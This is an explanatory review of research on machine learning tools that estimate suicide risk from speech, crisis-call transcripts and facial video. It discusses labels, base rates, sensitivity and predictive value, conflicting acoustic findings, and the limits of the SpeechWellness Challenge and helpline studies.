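# Detecting suicide risk from voice and image data with AI: accuracy, privacy and clinical safeguards

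## What these tools try to detect, and the terms used to judge them

Researchers train machine learning models to estimate a person's suicide risk from how they speak, how their face and body move on video, or which pictures they post online. The work on voice is more than two decades old but still small in scale. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) found 33 studies from 2000 to 2024, with a median of 67 participants. Much of the interest comes from the hope that a recording shows signs of risk even when the person denies it when asked directly.

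The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year in its *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives the age-adjusted rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people.

### Four targets under one name

These models learn from recordings or pictures that each come with a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce, such as a questionnaire score, a counsellor's rating or a recorded attempt. Papers use "suicide risk" for labels that have little in common. Marie and colleagues counted people as "at risk" if they had suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan), a past attempt or a high score on a psychological scale, or if a clinician judged them to be at risk.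 Anyone building or buying a tool needs to know which of four targets it is designed for: current ideation, a clinician's or counsellor's rating, a later attempt, or a later death.

Suicidal ideation is common. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025. Among adults, 5.3% reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 1.8% had made a plan. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 10.3% reported serious thoughts and 5.1% had made a plan. These figures cover a whole year, so the share of people who have such thoughts on the day a tool records them should be lower.

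There is no national figure for how common a rating is, because ratings exist only for people who have been assessed. The proportion depends on who comes to the service and what threshold the staff use. For example, in *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) screened 715 university students in southwest China by questionnaire. Counsellors interviewed those who screened positive and confirmed suicidal ideation in 48 students, or 6.7% of the 715.

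Attempts are rarer. In the SAMHSA survey, 0.9% of adults and 2.9% of adolescents reported one in the past year. The rate is much higher among people who have recently left hospital. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that put one-year rates of self-harm at 1.5% in the general population, 6.5% after discharge from a psychiatric ward, and 16% after discharge from hospital treatment for self-harm. Self-harm is broader than attempted suicide because it can include acts without any intent to die. Some voice studies also use a past attempt as the label, but detecting a past attempt from a voice is not the same as predicting a later one, and clinicians can often find past attempts in the notes.

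Deaths by suicide are rarer still. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 48,789 in 2025 from provisional data. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, used a slightly higher, later provisional count in *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), so "about 49,000" is a safe figure. Compared with the SAMHSA survey, that is one death for roughly every 60 people who reported an attempt and every 340 who reported serious thoughts. Spittal and colleagues used one-year rates of death by suicide of 0.01% in the general population, 0.5% after discharge from a psychiatric ward and 2.0% after discharge following self-harm. Even this label contains errors, because WHO warns that officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent, and only 86 of the 183 countries in its 2021 estimates have death registration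 good enough to use directly.

Detecting suicidal ideation does not identify most of the people who go on to die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed ideation and whether they later died by suicide. About 41% of those who died had expressed ideation at the earlier assessment. In the studies that followed groups forward, for nine years on average, 1.7% of the people who expressed ideation died by suicide. Outside psychiatric settings, the two figures were 22% and 0.3%. Results varied widely between studies, so none of these numbers is precise, but a perfect detector of expressed ideation would still have missed more than half of the deaths, and nearly everyone it identified would have survived the follow-up. A tool's accuracy in detecting ideation is therefore not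 evidence that it can predict deaths. Ideation is still worth detecting because it is a sign of serious distress and calls for a careful assessment whatever happens later.

### How clinicians ask, and why people conceal

Clinicians now assess suicide risk mostly by asking questions, in an interview or on a form. The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale is the instrument that appears most often in this literature. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, a study from Nairobi, lists the scale's five levels of ideation in order of severity: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. Further questions cover how frequent, lasting and controllable the thoughts are, what keeps the person from acting on them, and any attempts or preparations. Another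 Nairobi study, *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality*, used a self-report version that young people completed in about five minutes. It counted ideation as recent if it occurred within the past month, and behaviour if it occurred within the past three months.

An early validation paper, *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), found that the risk of a later attempt was about four times as high for adolescents whose worst-ever ideation had included intent, with or without a plan, as for those with current ideation in general. A model that gives a passing wish to be dead and a plan the same label loses this difference in risk.

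Many researchers assess children and adolescents with the MINI-KID, a structured psychiatric interview with a module on suicide. It supplied the labels for the SpeechWellness Challenge, a 2025 competition to identify current suicide risk from adolescents' speech. *Suicide Risk Assessment Using Multimodal Speech Features* (2025) used the competition's recordings of 600 Chinese adolescents, 300 with current risk and 300 without. The organisers asked every team to print a warning that the labels reflect immediate answers and "should not be interpreted as a prediction of future suicidal behaviour". *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (2025), whose results are also based on MINI-KID labels, states that a self-report tool cannot capture every aspect of suicide risk.

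All of these instruments depend on candid answers, which many people do not give. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* summarises a meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues, who estimated that fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. Women disclosed more often than men, and people disclosed less in speech than in writing online.

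Across these studies, the most common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts is fear of what will happen after disclosure. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a survey of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who hid suicidal ideation feared the practical consequences of telling, mainly involuntary hospitalisation. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, also found that this was the top motive, and some posters regretted having been honest with a clinician. According to *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, male patients in general practice also worried about seeming unmanly, and young people worried about losing their privacy and being labelled. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat soldiers and veterans described a stigma that persists despite official efforts against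 it. *Characterizing Silence* reports that adolescents kept silent towards family and friends because they feared a bad reaction, did not want intervention, felt their thoughts were not serious enough to mention, or wanted to cope alone.

The main argument for using voice and images is that people choose their words but have less control over the fine coordination of breath, larynx and face. Marie and colleagues describe the supposed mechanism for speech, in which disturbed mood changes muscle control and thinking, and those changes alter the voice in ways that software can measure. If so, a model might detect risk in someone who answers "no" to every question.

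The argument is plausible, but the usual way of building these models does little to test it. If a student hides suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire that supplies the label, the student is labelled "not at risk", and training pushes the model to give similar voices a low score. To avoid this, Lyu and colleagues excluded students who scored high on a set of questions designed to detect concealment. This made the labels cleaner but removed the people the argument is about. A better test would record people who deny suicidal ideation, then use later disclosure or follow-up to find out which of them had it.

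Not everyone who dies by suicide without having reported suicidal thoughts was concealing them. In *Genetic Liabilities to Neuropsychiatric Conditions in Suicide Deaths With No Prior Suicidality*, Coon, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied 2,769 people in Utah who died by suicide. For 1,337 of them, diagnoses and clinical notes showed no earlier suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This group had lower inherited risk, on average, for depression, anxiety and neuroticism than the rest of the sample, which would not be expected if they had the same illnesses and had only hidden them better. The differences are small and clinical notes miss a lot, so the study cannot show how many of the 1,337 hid suicidal thoughts. But it suggests that some of them may have had little suicidal ideation to detect until very late.

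Reducing the threat of hospitalisation could also make people less likely to conceal suicidal thoughts, without any recording. In the survey of psychotherapy clients, nearly half of those who had hidden such thoughts said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

### From recording to response

These tools extract features from a recording, combine them into a score, and raise a flag for a human to respond to if the score passes a threshold. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, for example, students read 16 set sentences into their own phones through a small program inside the messaging app WeChat. Software cleaned up the noise, checked that each student had read the right words, and computed 570 acoustic features for each sentence. Acoustic features are numbers that describe the sound of speech, such as its pitch or loudness, rather than its words. The researchers averaged each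 student's features over the 16 sentences, kept the 16 most informative features, and fed them to several kinds of model. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees into one score.

A flag is a score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people at risk but also sends more people who are not at risk to an interview, so setting it is as much a decision about people and staffing as about software. The random forest flagged 35 of the 48 students with confirmed ideation and 10 of 48 comparison students. Nobody had to act on those flags, because counsellors had already identified the students with ideation by interview. The experiment therefore did not test the final step, in which a trained person reviews a flag and decides what to do next.

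For photographs or video, the features describe images instead of sound. A speech language model, a large language model that takes recorded speech as input, can use both the sound and the words without a hand-made list of features. The later steps stay the same.

Researchers have tested the chain in a range of settings. Of the 33 voice studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed, seven involved hospital inpatients or emergency patients, three involved callers to psychological helplines, two involved soldiers or veterans, and one dealt with online and social media. The work with students in Chongqing and adolescents in the SpeechWellness Challenge reflects a newer interest in schools and universities. In a clinic, a professional is usually already in the room. On a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which anyone can call or text, the caller has chosen to make contact and a counsellor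 is there to respond. An online platform may have neither a counsellor nor a user who has chosen to make contact, so someone has to set up the human response from scratch.

### Measuring how well a tool separates people

Suppose a tool scores 100 invented people, of whom 10 are at risk by whatever label the makers chose.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
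| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In this example, a tool screens 100 people, 10 of whom are at risk, and flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group over a stated period, here 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome or later have it, here 8 of 26, or 31%. A tool described as "80% accurate" because its sensitivity and specificity are both 80% can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags.

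Many papers report plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, which is 80 of 100 in the table. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a tool detects a rare outcome, because a tool that flagged nobody would classify 90 of the 100 correctly and miss all 10 people with the outcome.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the makers lower it until the tool flags 9 of the 10 people at risk, it might also flag 36 of the other 90. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 60%, and only 9 of the 45 people flagged are at risk.

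Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. If 50 of the 100 people were at risk, the original tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 40 of them and 10 of the others, and its positive predictive value would be 80%. A case-control study has this effect because it picks people with and without the outcome, often in equal numbers, whatever the true base rate. Lyu and colleagues used this design, so the 78% of their flagged students who had ideation is partly due to the even split. Spittal and colleagues warn that high predictive values in suicide research may come from the design. The drop in positive predictive value is far steeper for deaths in real populations than in this table.

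The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person at risk scores higher than a randomly chosen person not at risk, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The invented group contains 900 such pairs (10 times 90), so an AUC of 0.85 would mean that the person at risk has the higher score in 765 of them. The random forest in the student study had an AUC of 0.813. The AUC is useful for comparing models on the same people, but a service cannot use it to work out how many interviews a week of flags would lead to.

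Some tools report a probability instead of just a score. For these tools, calibration also matters, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated tool gives each person in a group a 10% chance of attempting suicide within a year, about one in ten of them would be expected to do so.

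## Scoring suicide risk from a voice recording

### From sound wave to score

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. Software has to reduce that list to one score, and most research teams follow roughly the same steps. In *Exploring Gender-Specific Speech Patterns in Automatic Suicide Risk Assessment* (2024), for example, Gerczuk, Amiriparian and colleagues recorded 20 emergency patients at a psychiatric department in Augsburg, Germany. Each patient read three short stories aloud twice. The researchers evened out the volume and cut the recordings into 1,160 sentences of about five seconds each.

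The software then moves a short window along each sentence. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Fusion Multimodal Network for SpeechWellness Detection*, used 40-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 20 milliseconds. A voice hardly changes in that time, so the software can measure its pitch, loudness and energy at each frequency. A five-second sentence produces about 250 windows, and the software summarises their measurements with averages, spreads and percentiles. One standard set of these summaries, eGeMAPS, has 88 numbers for each stretch of speech, and a larger set, ComParE, has 6,373.

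Finally, a classifier turns the numbers into a score. Gerczuk and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, b: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. During training, the software adjusts the weights to put sentences from high-risk patients above zero and the others below it, with as wide a gap as possible. Each patient's result was the majority vote of their sentences. The dataset is smaller than its 1,160 sentences make it look, because each label applies to a patient and there were only 20 patients.

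### What the features measure

Pitch is the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, measured in hertz (Hz). Jitter is how much the length of this cycle varies from one cycle to the next, and shimmer is how much its strength varies. At 200 Hz a cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so if neighbouring cycles differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average, jitter is 1%. Marie and colleagues cite earlier work in which depressed people spoke more slowly than healthy people, with lower and flatter pitch and more jitter and shimmer. The usual explanation is that depression slows movement, including the movements of speech, and makes control of the vocal folds less steady.

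Formants are the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, and they make "ee" sound different from "ah". They shift with the position of the tongue and jaw, so slow or tense articulation should change them. They also depend on the length of the throat and mouth, so they differ between children and adults, and between men and women, whatever their mood.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) describe the overall shape of the sound spectrum. To compute them, Sun and colleagues passed each window through 128 filters, spaced to match human hearing, and compressed the output into 40 numbers. MFCCs pick up many changes in articulation and voice quality, but it is hard to describe in words what any single coefficient measures. In a 2021 study of US veterans that Marie and colleagues reviewed, the eleventh coefficient varied less over time in the at-risk group, which the researchers took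 as a sign of a monotonous voice.

Pauses and hesitations are easier to interpret. If low mood slows thinking, a person should make more slips and take longer to find words. In another study in the review, of 246 people, accuracy rose from 54–69% with sound features alone to 77–78% when the researchers added hesitations and speech errors.

A voice sounds breathy when the vocal folds do not close fully and air leaks through. Software estimates breathiness from the share of each vibration cycle in which the folds are open, or from the balance of tone and noise. Slack muscles would explain a breathier voice in someone with depression. In a 2013 study of 16 adolescents, the folds were open for 42% of the cycle in the suicidal group and 31% in the comparison group.

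Stress and agitation should have the opposite effect on several of these features, because tense muscles tend to raise pitch and loudness and move energy towards higher frequencies. The theory therefore predicts a low, dull voice in someone slowed down by depression and a high, sharp voice in someone who is agitated. Suicidal people can be in either state, or both, so almost any difference in pitch can look like support for the theory after the fact.

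### Findings that point in opposite directions

Marie and colleagues conclude that jitter, pitch and several other features consistently separate people at risk from others. Many studies in their table of results find differences, but some of these run in opposite directions. The averages below all come from that table.

| Feature | Study | Not at risk | At risk | Direction in at-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
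| Pitch (Hz) | Saavedra, reading aloud | 236 | 214 | Lower |
| Pitch (Hz) | Figueroa, vowel "a" | 182 | 214 | Higher |
| Pitch (Hz) | Venek, adolescents | 151 | 221 | Higher |
| Jitter | Ozdas, men only | 0.0165 | 0.0217 | Higher |
| Jitter | Saavedra, vowel "a" | 0.42 | 0.83 | Higher |
| Jitter | Figueroa, vowel "a" | 0.73 | 0.63 | Lower |

The jitter figures are on different scales, so only their direction can be compared between studies. The first two formants were lower in Saavedra's at-risk group and higher in Figueroa's. The evidence on breathiness is also unsettled, since Figueroa's at-risk adolescents had less noise in their voices than the others did. The 70 Hz gap in Venek's study is most of the usual pitch difference between men and women. That would be a surprisingly large effect of mood, so it would be sensible to check the sexes and ages in each group before accepting it.

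The groups also overlap widely, even where the difference between them is statistically clear. In Saavedra's reading task, average pitch differed by 22 Hz between the groups, while individuals typically varied from their own group's average by 33 to 40 Hz. If pitch follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen at-risk speaker would have a lower voice than a randomly chosen speaker from the other group only about two times in three.

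The results may conflict for several reasons. One is the speaking task, since pitch was lower only in at-risk women when Saavedra's participants answered an open question instead of reading. Another is medication. Some psychiatric drugs dry the mouth or slur speech, and most of the studies did not report who was taking them. The comparison group also matters. In 2004, Ozdas and colleagues used jitter and the slope of the spectrum to separate suicidal men from healthy men with 85% accuracy, but from depressed men with only 75%. These features therefore probably reflect depression in part. Depression is far more common than suicide risk, and a short questionnaire can already detect it.

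Sex may be another reason. Gerczuk and colleagues studied ten men and ten women, all with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. A doctor rated each patient's near-term risk from 1 to 6, and four men and three women were at high risk, with a rating of 5 or 6. The high-risk men sounded more agitated than the other men, with more energy at high frequencies. The high-risk women had lower pitch and sounded less aroused than the other women, which is closer to how depressed speech is usually described, although their voices were less breathy than that description suggests. The researchers cite an earlier study in which agitation was associated with past suicide attempts in men but not in women.

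Gerczuk and colleagues got their best result when they trained separate classifiers for men and women. Using features from a pretrained speech model that other researchers had tuned to recognise emotion, they reached a balanced accuracy of 81% (the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%). With one classifier for both sexes, the same features scored 45% to 49%. If risk raises a feature in men and lowers it in women, a single weight for that feature cannot be right for both.

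The 81% is unreliable, though, because it is the highest of 24 combinations of features and settings, and a single high-risk patient changes it by about seven points. When the researchers tested the women's classifier on one high-risk woman, they had only two others to train it on. The opposite patterns in men and women are too uncertain to build into a product, but they are a reason for any larger study to report results for each sex separately.

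### Three generations of method

Until a few years ago, nearly all researchers used hand-designed features and a simple classifier. Among the studies Marie and colleagues reviewed, 29 used classifiers, and 12 of those used support vector machines. This approach suits small samples and lets a clinician see which features drove a score, but someone has to choose in advance which features to measure.

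Pretrained speech encoders remove that decision. An encoder is a neural network, trained on a huge amount of ordinary speech, that turns any new recording into a list of numbers. One version of wav2vec 2.0, for example, was trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. OpenAI's Whisper was trained mainly to transcribe speech. Researchers then train a small classifier on the encoder's output or adjust the encoder itself (fine-tuning). They hope the encoder already captures most of the variation between voices, so that a few hundred labelled recordings are enough to identify the variation related to suicide risk.

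Speech language models take in a written question along with the recording, so the model's answer can also depend on what the person was asked.

*Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection Using Whisper and Large Language Models* (Cui, Lei and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison on the same people. The researchers recorded 1,179 pupils aged 10 to 18 at 47 schools in Guangdong, China, answering the question "How would you describe yourself?" Based on a psychiatric interview, they labelled 53.5% of the pupils as at risk. The test group had 119 pupils.

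| Method | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "at risk" for everyone | Nothing | About 54% |
| 88 hand-made features, support vector machine | Sound | 54% |
| Two earlier encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and BERT | Sound and words | 69% |
| Whisper, fully fine-tuned | Sound | 76% |
| Baichuan2 language model, fully fine-tuned | Words | 76% |
| Whisper and Baichuan2 together | Sound and words | 77% |
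| Vote of three combined systems, best result | Sound and words | 81% |

Hand-made features did no better than giving everyone the same answer. The encoders did much better, and Whisper did so even though the researchers had removed the pauses between utterances, one of the more plausible signs of risk. Whisper's "sound only" result needs some care because the model was trained to transcribe, so its output carries information about the words as well as the voice. Adding a language model to Whisper improved the result by one point.

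It is less clear that speech language models improve on encoders. When Cui and colleagues fed Whisper's output directly into a language model, accuracy was 69% to 74%, lower than with Whisper alone. *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* compared a speech language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with Whisper on ten speaking tasks. Neither was reliably better when trained separately for each task, but when trained on all ten together, Qwen2.5-Omni did better on eight. So far, the speech language model seems to be better at handling varied questions, but it may not extract more information from any one recording.

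Language models have done badly at this task without training on labelled examples. Cui and colleagues showed a small model from 2024 five examples and asked it to judge the rest. It gave no usable answer for 45 of the 119 pupils and was right about 69% of the others. Newer models may do better.

### What words add to sound

The best-known early evidence that words help is a 2017 study by Pestian and colleagues of interviews with 379 people. It combined measures of voice quality with counts of words and word pairs from the transcripts. Marie and colleagues report two different sets of results for the study, possibly for different comparison groups. Adding words to sound raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.92 in one set and from 0.76 to 0.87 in the other. Both gains are large for this field.

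Other studies found smaller gains. In the study of 124 US veterans, adding words raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.76 to 0.80. But logistic regression, a simpler classifier, reached 0.78 with sound alone, and adding words did not improve it.

The sound of a person's voice might reveal suicide risk that they deny, but a transcript can help only if they say something revealing. People can hide suicidal thoughts from a language model, as they can from a counsellor, by not mentioning them. A buyer may therefore find that a tool that gets most of its accuracy from words is good at spotting disclosures, which is useful when nobody has time to listen to every call, but does little for people who conceal their thoughts.

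Adding facts about the patient can make a prediction from voice more accurate. *Non Invasive Suicide Risk Prediction Through Speech Analysis* (2024), by the same group as the Augsburg study, reports a balanced accuracy of 66.2% from speech alone in a sample of 20 patients. This rose to 94.4% when the researchers added information such as the history of suicide attempts. With so few patients, neither figure is precise. A developer who combines a voice score with patient history should also publish the result for history alone. Otherwise, a buyer cannot tell how much the recording contributed.

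### The SpeechWellness Challenge

The SpeechWellness Challenge of 2025 gave many teams the same recordings and kept the answers to the final test secret, which makes its results more trustworthy than those of most earlier studies. The recordings came from 600 adolescents, half of them at risk, at 47 schools in Yunfu, a city in Guangdong. Each adolescent answered a question about moments of extreme distress and how they manage them, read a fable aloud, and described a picture of a face. Teams had recordings from 400 people for training, 100 for development and 100 for the final test. The organisers had altered the voices to protect the speakers, and their own encoder-based system scored about the same on the original and altered recordings (60% and 61%).

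The organisers' system with hand-made features scored 51%. Only 14 of the 186 entries beat the encoder-based system's 61%, and the best reached 74%. Because the test included only 100 people, the margin of error around that figure runs from about 65% to 82%, and the highest of 186 scores is likely to include some luck. The best of 186 coin-flipping systems would be expected to score around 63% or 64%, so the winning system did detect something, but it was still wrong about one adolescent in four in a sample where half were at risk.

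*Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. The team began with a vote among six audio-only models, which scored 71% on the development data but 54% on the test. They then replaced one of the six with two models that read the transcripts, and gave extra weight to one of these, the language model DeepSeek-R1. The new vote scored 77% on the development data and 74% on the test. Some of the 20-point gain on the test is probably chance, because the same change gained only six points on the development data.

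For its part in the vote, DeepSeek-R1 read each answer to the question about distress and marked five things as present or absent: self-harm, pressure from family or friends, support from others, unhealthy ways of coping, and exercise. A random forest using only those five marks had an accuracy of 65% in cross-validation, slightly above any single audio model. A school counsellor could note the same five things while listening to the answer. Cui and colleagues, who drew on the same programme of school interviews, say that the researchers picked at-risk pupils for interview partly because of past self-harm or suicidal behaviour. The self-harm mark is therefore very close to one of the criteria used to select those pupils.

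Other teams had similar trouble with sound. *Suicide Risk Assessment Using Multimodal Speech Features* reports three entries that combined sound and words, which scored 63% to 70% in development and 45% to 56% on the final test. Sun and colleagues used the development set as their test and got 49% to 51% from sound, 50% from text and 54% from everything together. Roquefort, Ducorroy and Riad (2025), in *In-context learning capabilities of Large Language Models to detect suicide risk*, worked only from transcripts because the organisers had altered the voices. The large drop between development and test scores raises a question about how researchers across the field test their models.

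The two groups in the challenge also had different sex ratios. Among the 500 adolescents whose labels the teams could see, the at-risk group had 61 boys and 189 girls, and the other group had 93 boys and 157 girls. Labelling every girl "at risk" and every boy "not at risk" would have been right for 282 of the 500, or 56%. That matches or beats the test scores of the audio-only vote and of all three entries in *Suicide Risk Assessment Using Multimodal Speech Features*. Pitch and formants reveal a speaker's sex fairly well, so a model could reach 56% without detecting any distress. The at-risk group was also about seven months older on average, at ages when voices are changing. Sex and age may be risk factors, but they can be found out without a recording. Future challenges should match the groups on both, or at least publish how well a model does with sex and age alone.

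### One model for ten speaking tasks

The ten-task study draws on the same programme of school recordings, so it does not independently confirm the results of the challenge or of Cui and colleagues. It is larger, with 1,223 adolescents, 53.4% of them at risk. The participants named animals, described themselves, recalled a happy memory, explained how they manage distress, read a passage and a list of words, described three faces, and thought of uses for an empty box.

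To handle all ten tasks with one model, the researchers added ten small sets of adjustable weights, called experts, to Qwen2.5-Omni, along with a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given recording. Average accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 62.8% for ten separately trained models. The researchers report very small errors for these averages, but those errors only measure how much results varied when they repeated the training three times. The test group had at most about 120 adolescents, and a different group of that size could easily have changed the average by more than the 2.8-point gain.

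Among the tasks, the question about managing distress gave by far the best result, 76%, compared with 66% for reading a passage and 63% for reading single words. Reading is the fairest test of sound because everyone says the same words, and these results suggest that there is some signal in the voice itself, though differences in sex and age may account for part of it. Talking freely about other topics helped little, since self-description and happy memories reached only 67%. The winning entry in the challenge also relied heavily on answers to the question about distress.

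The combined model was also better calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 10 percentage points to 6. When the researchers set aside the least confident predictions, accuracy on the rest rose, but it barely improved when they did the same with the separately trained models. A service could therefore pass low-confidence recordings to a person. But the confidence figures come from a sample in which more than half the people were at risk, so a school would have to recalibrate the model before using it on its pupils.

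### Crisis calls

Two studies from 2026 used real calls instead of set tasks, and in both, most of the accuracy came from the words spoken. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 154 calls to a Chinese support hotline, totalling about 100 hours. Two experts had sorted the calls into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. These labels are broader than suicide risk, because callers can be in crisis for other reasons. Choosing the largest group every time would be right for 37% of calls.

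Hand-made features from the caller's voice gave 49% accuracy, and a fine-tuned speech language model gave 56%. Turning the sound into text worked much better. One model transcribed the call, and another detected signs of emotion in the audio and added them to the transcript as notes, such as "trembling voice, obvious sobbing, low volume". A language model trained on these annotated transcripts classified 80.5% of calls correctly, compared with 76.4% without the notes. This gain of about four points is uncertain because accuracy varied by six to nine points between the five rounds of testing. Splitting each call into five-minute pieces to get more training examples had a larger effect, raising accuracy by about nine points.

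A supervisor can check a written note such as "obvious sobbing" against the recording, but can't do this with a list of numbers from an encoder. This makes the notes useful however much they add to accuracy.

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used only the transcripts of calls, not the audio. They worked with Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline, which transcribed the calls on its own premises and removed names before sharing the text. They labelled the calls using the five ideation questions of the Columbia scale, which operators fill in during the call. They classed callers who had a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts as "at risk", and those whose thoughts included a method, intent or a plan as "high risk". They trained language models on the Arabic transcripts and on English machine translations of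 the same calls.

The test for high risk used 60 calls, 18 of them positive. The main English model flagged 16 of the 18 and 6 of the other 42, with an AUC of 0.93. The main Arabic model flagged 12 of the 18 and 3 of the other 42, with an AUC of 0.91. The sample is too small to say that translating into English first is better, and the English model's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 97%. But translation did not obviously hurt performance, which matters for languages with few models of their own.

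Milder ideation was harder to detect, with sensitivity and specificity both around 75% for the "at risk" label. The researchers suggest that people talk about a plan directly, while a passing wish to be dead sounds much like the general distress in many other calls. If they are right, language models will be better at finding the most urgent callers than at finding people early.

Many papers report macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two groups. A low score shows that a model performs poorly, but not whether it misses people at risk or flags too many who aren't. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a model that flagged nobody had a macro-F1 of 41, and models that flagged almost everyone had scores of 34 to 37. A buyer should therefore always ask for sensitivity and specificity too.

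The model's high scores in Lebanon may reflect an assessment that a person has just done rather than any subtle marker of risk. Operators ask the Columbia questions during the call, so many transcripts probably contain both the questions and the caller's answers. The model could still help a supervisor check calls afterwards. The researchers also suggest using it to remind operators to complete an assessment, which seems needed, since only 280 of the 528 calls with usable records had answers to all five questions. But 90 of the 528 had no answers at all, and the researchers excluded them because there was no label to compare with. An independent estimate would be most useful for those calls, and nobody yet knows how the model performs on them.

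## Scoring suicide risk from faces, video and photographs

A good result with one kind of image is no evidence that a tool will work with another, because interview video, posted pictures and portraits give a model very different information. Interview video records how someone's face and body move while they talk. The pictures someone posts online show what they chose to photograph and share, and the person may not appear in them. A portrait shows a face at one moment, and its appearance also depends on the lighting, the camera and the crop.

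### Measuring faces and bodies on video

Most face software measures muscle movements using the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements called action units. For example, one action unit pulls up the corners of the lips, and another raises the cheeks. Together they make a Duchenne smile, which psychologists usually take as a sign of real pleasure.

Programs such as OpenFace and PyAFAR analyze video frame by frame, at about 30 frames a second. In each frame they find the face, place points along the eyelids, brows, nose and lips, and estimate which action units are present. They also estimate the strength of some action units on a scale from 0 to 5. Researchers often add these strengths together under names such as "sadness" or "disgust", but the totals measure muscle movements, not what the person felt.

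Software tracks the eyes, head and body mostly with geometry. It divides the gap between the eyelids by the width of the eye. This ratio falls towards zero in a blink, and its rate of change shows how fast the eyes open and close. For gaze, a neural network estimates how far up or down and left or right the eyes are pointing. Three angles describe the position of the head, for nodding, turning and tilting, and researchers measure head movement by how much or how fast those angles change. For posture, another network marks the joints. Software then computes distances such as wrist to nose, which shows when people touch their faces, and divides them by a fixed length on the body so that sitting closer to the camera doesn't change the result.

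These measurements can be poor. *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment* (Gratch, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared PyAFAR with trained human coders on 26 videos. For the five action units the researchers later used, the software and the coders agreed well about when a movement was absent, with scores of 0.92 or more out of 1. They agreed badly about when it was present, with scores of 0.28 for raising the inner brows, 0.22 for pulling up the corners of the lips, and 0 for pulling them down. Overall agreement looked high only because faces are still most of the time.

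### What interview video has found

Galatzer-Levy, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Visual and Auditory Digital Markers of Suicidality*, filmed 20 inpatients in Zurich soon after their admission for a suicide attempt or suicidal ideation. Each patient talked about neutral, good and bad experiences in six one-minute clips. The researchers compared the clips with the patient's score on a questionnaire about the severity of ideation, adjusting for age and sex.

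Patients with more severe ideation moved their heads up and down less (p = 0.006, meaning that if there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about 6 of every 1,000 such studies). They also talked less, and their faces showed less sadness, surprise and disgust. Expressions of happiness were not linked to severity. For the link between severity and overall expressiveness, the paper gives p as 0.10 in the abstract and the table but 0.01 in the text. The other statistics in the table fit 0.10, so this link is uncertain. The paper also describes the p values for individual emotions as corrected for testing six emotions, but they match the uncorrected statistics. Correcting them would leave sadness and surprise below the usual limit of 0.05 but raise disgust to about 0.07.

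All 20 patients were in hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so the study provides some evidence about severity but not about whether the measures can distinguish suicidal patients from others. The researchers chose their measures on the theory that low serotonin reduces movement, speech and expression. They did not measure serotonin, though, and depression or medication could have the same effects.

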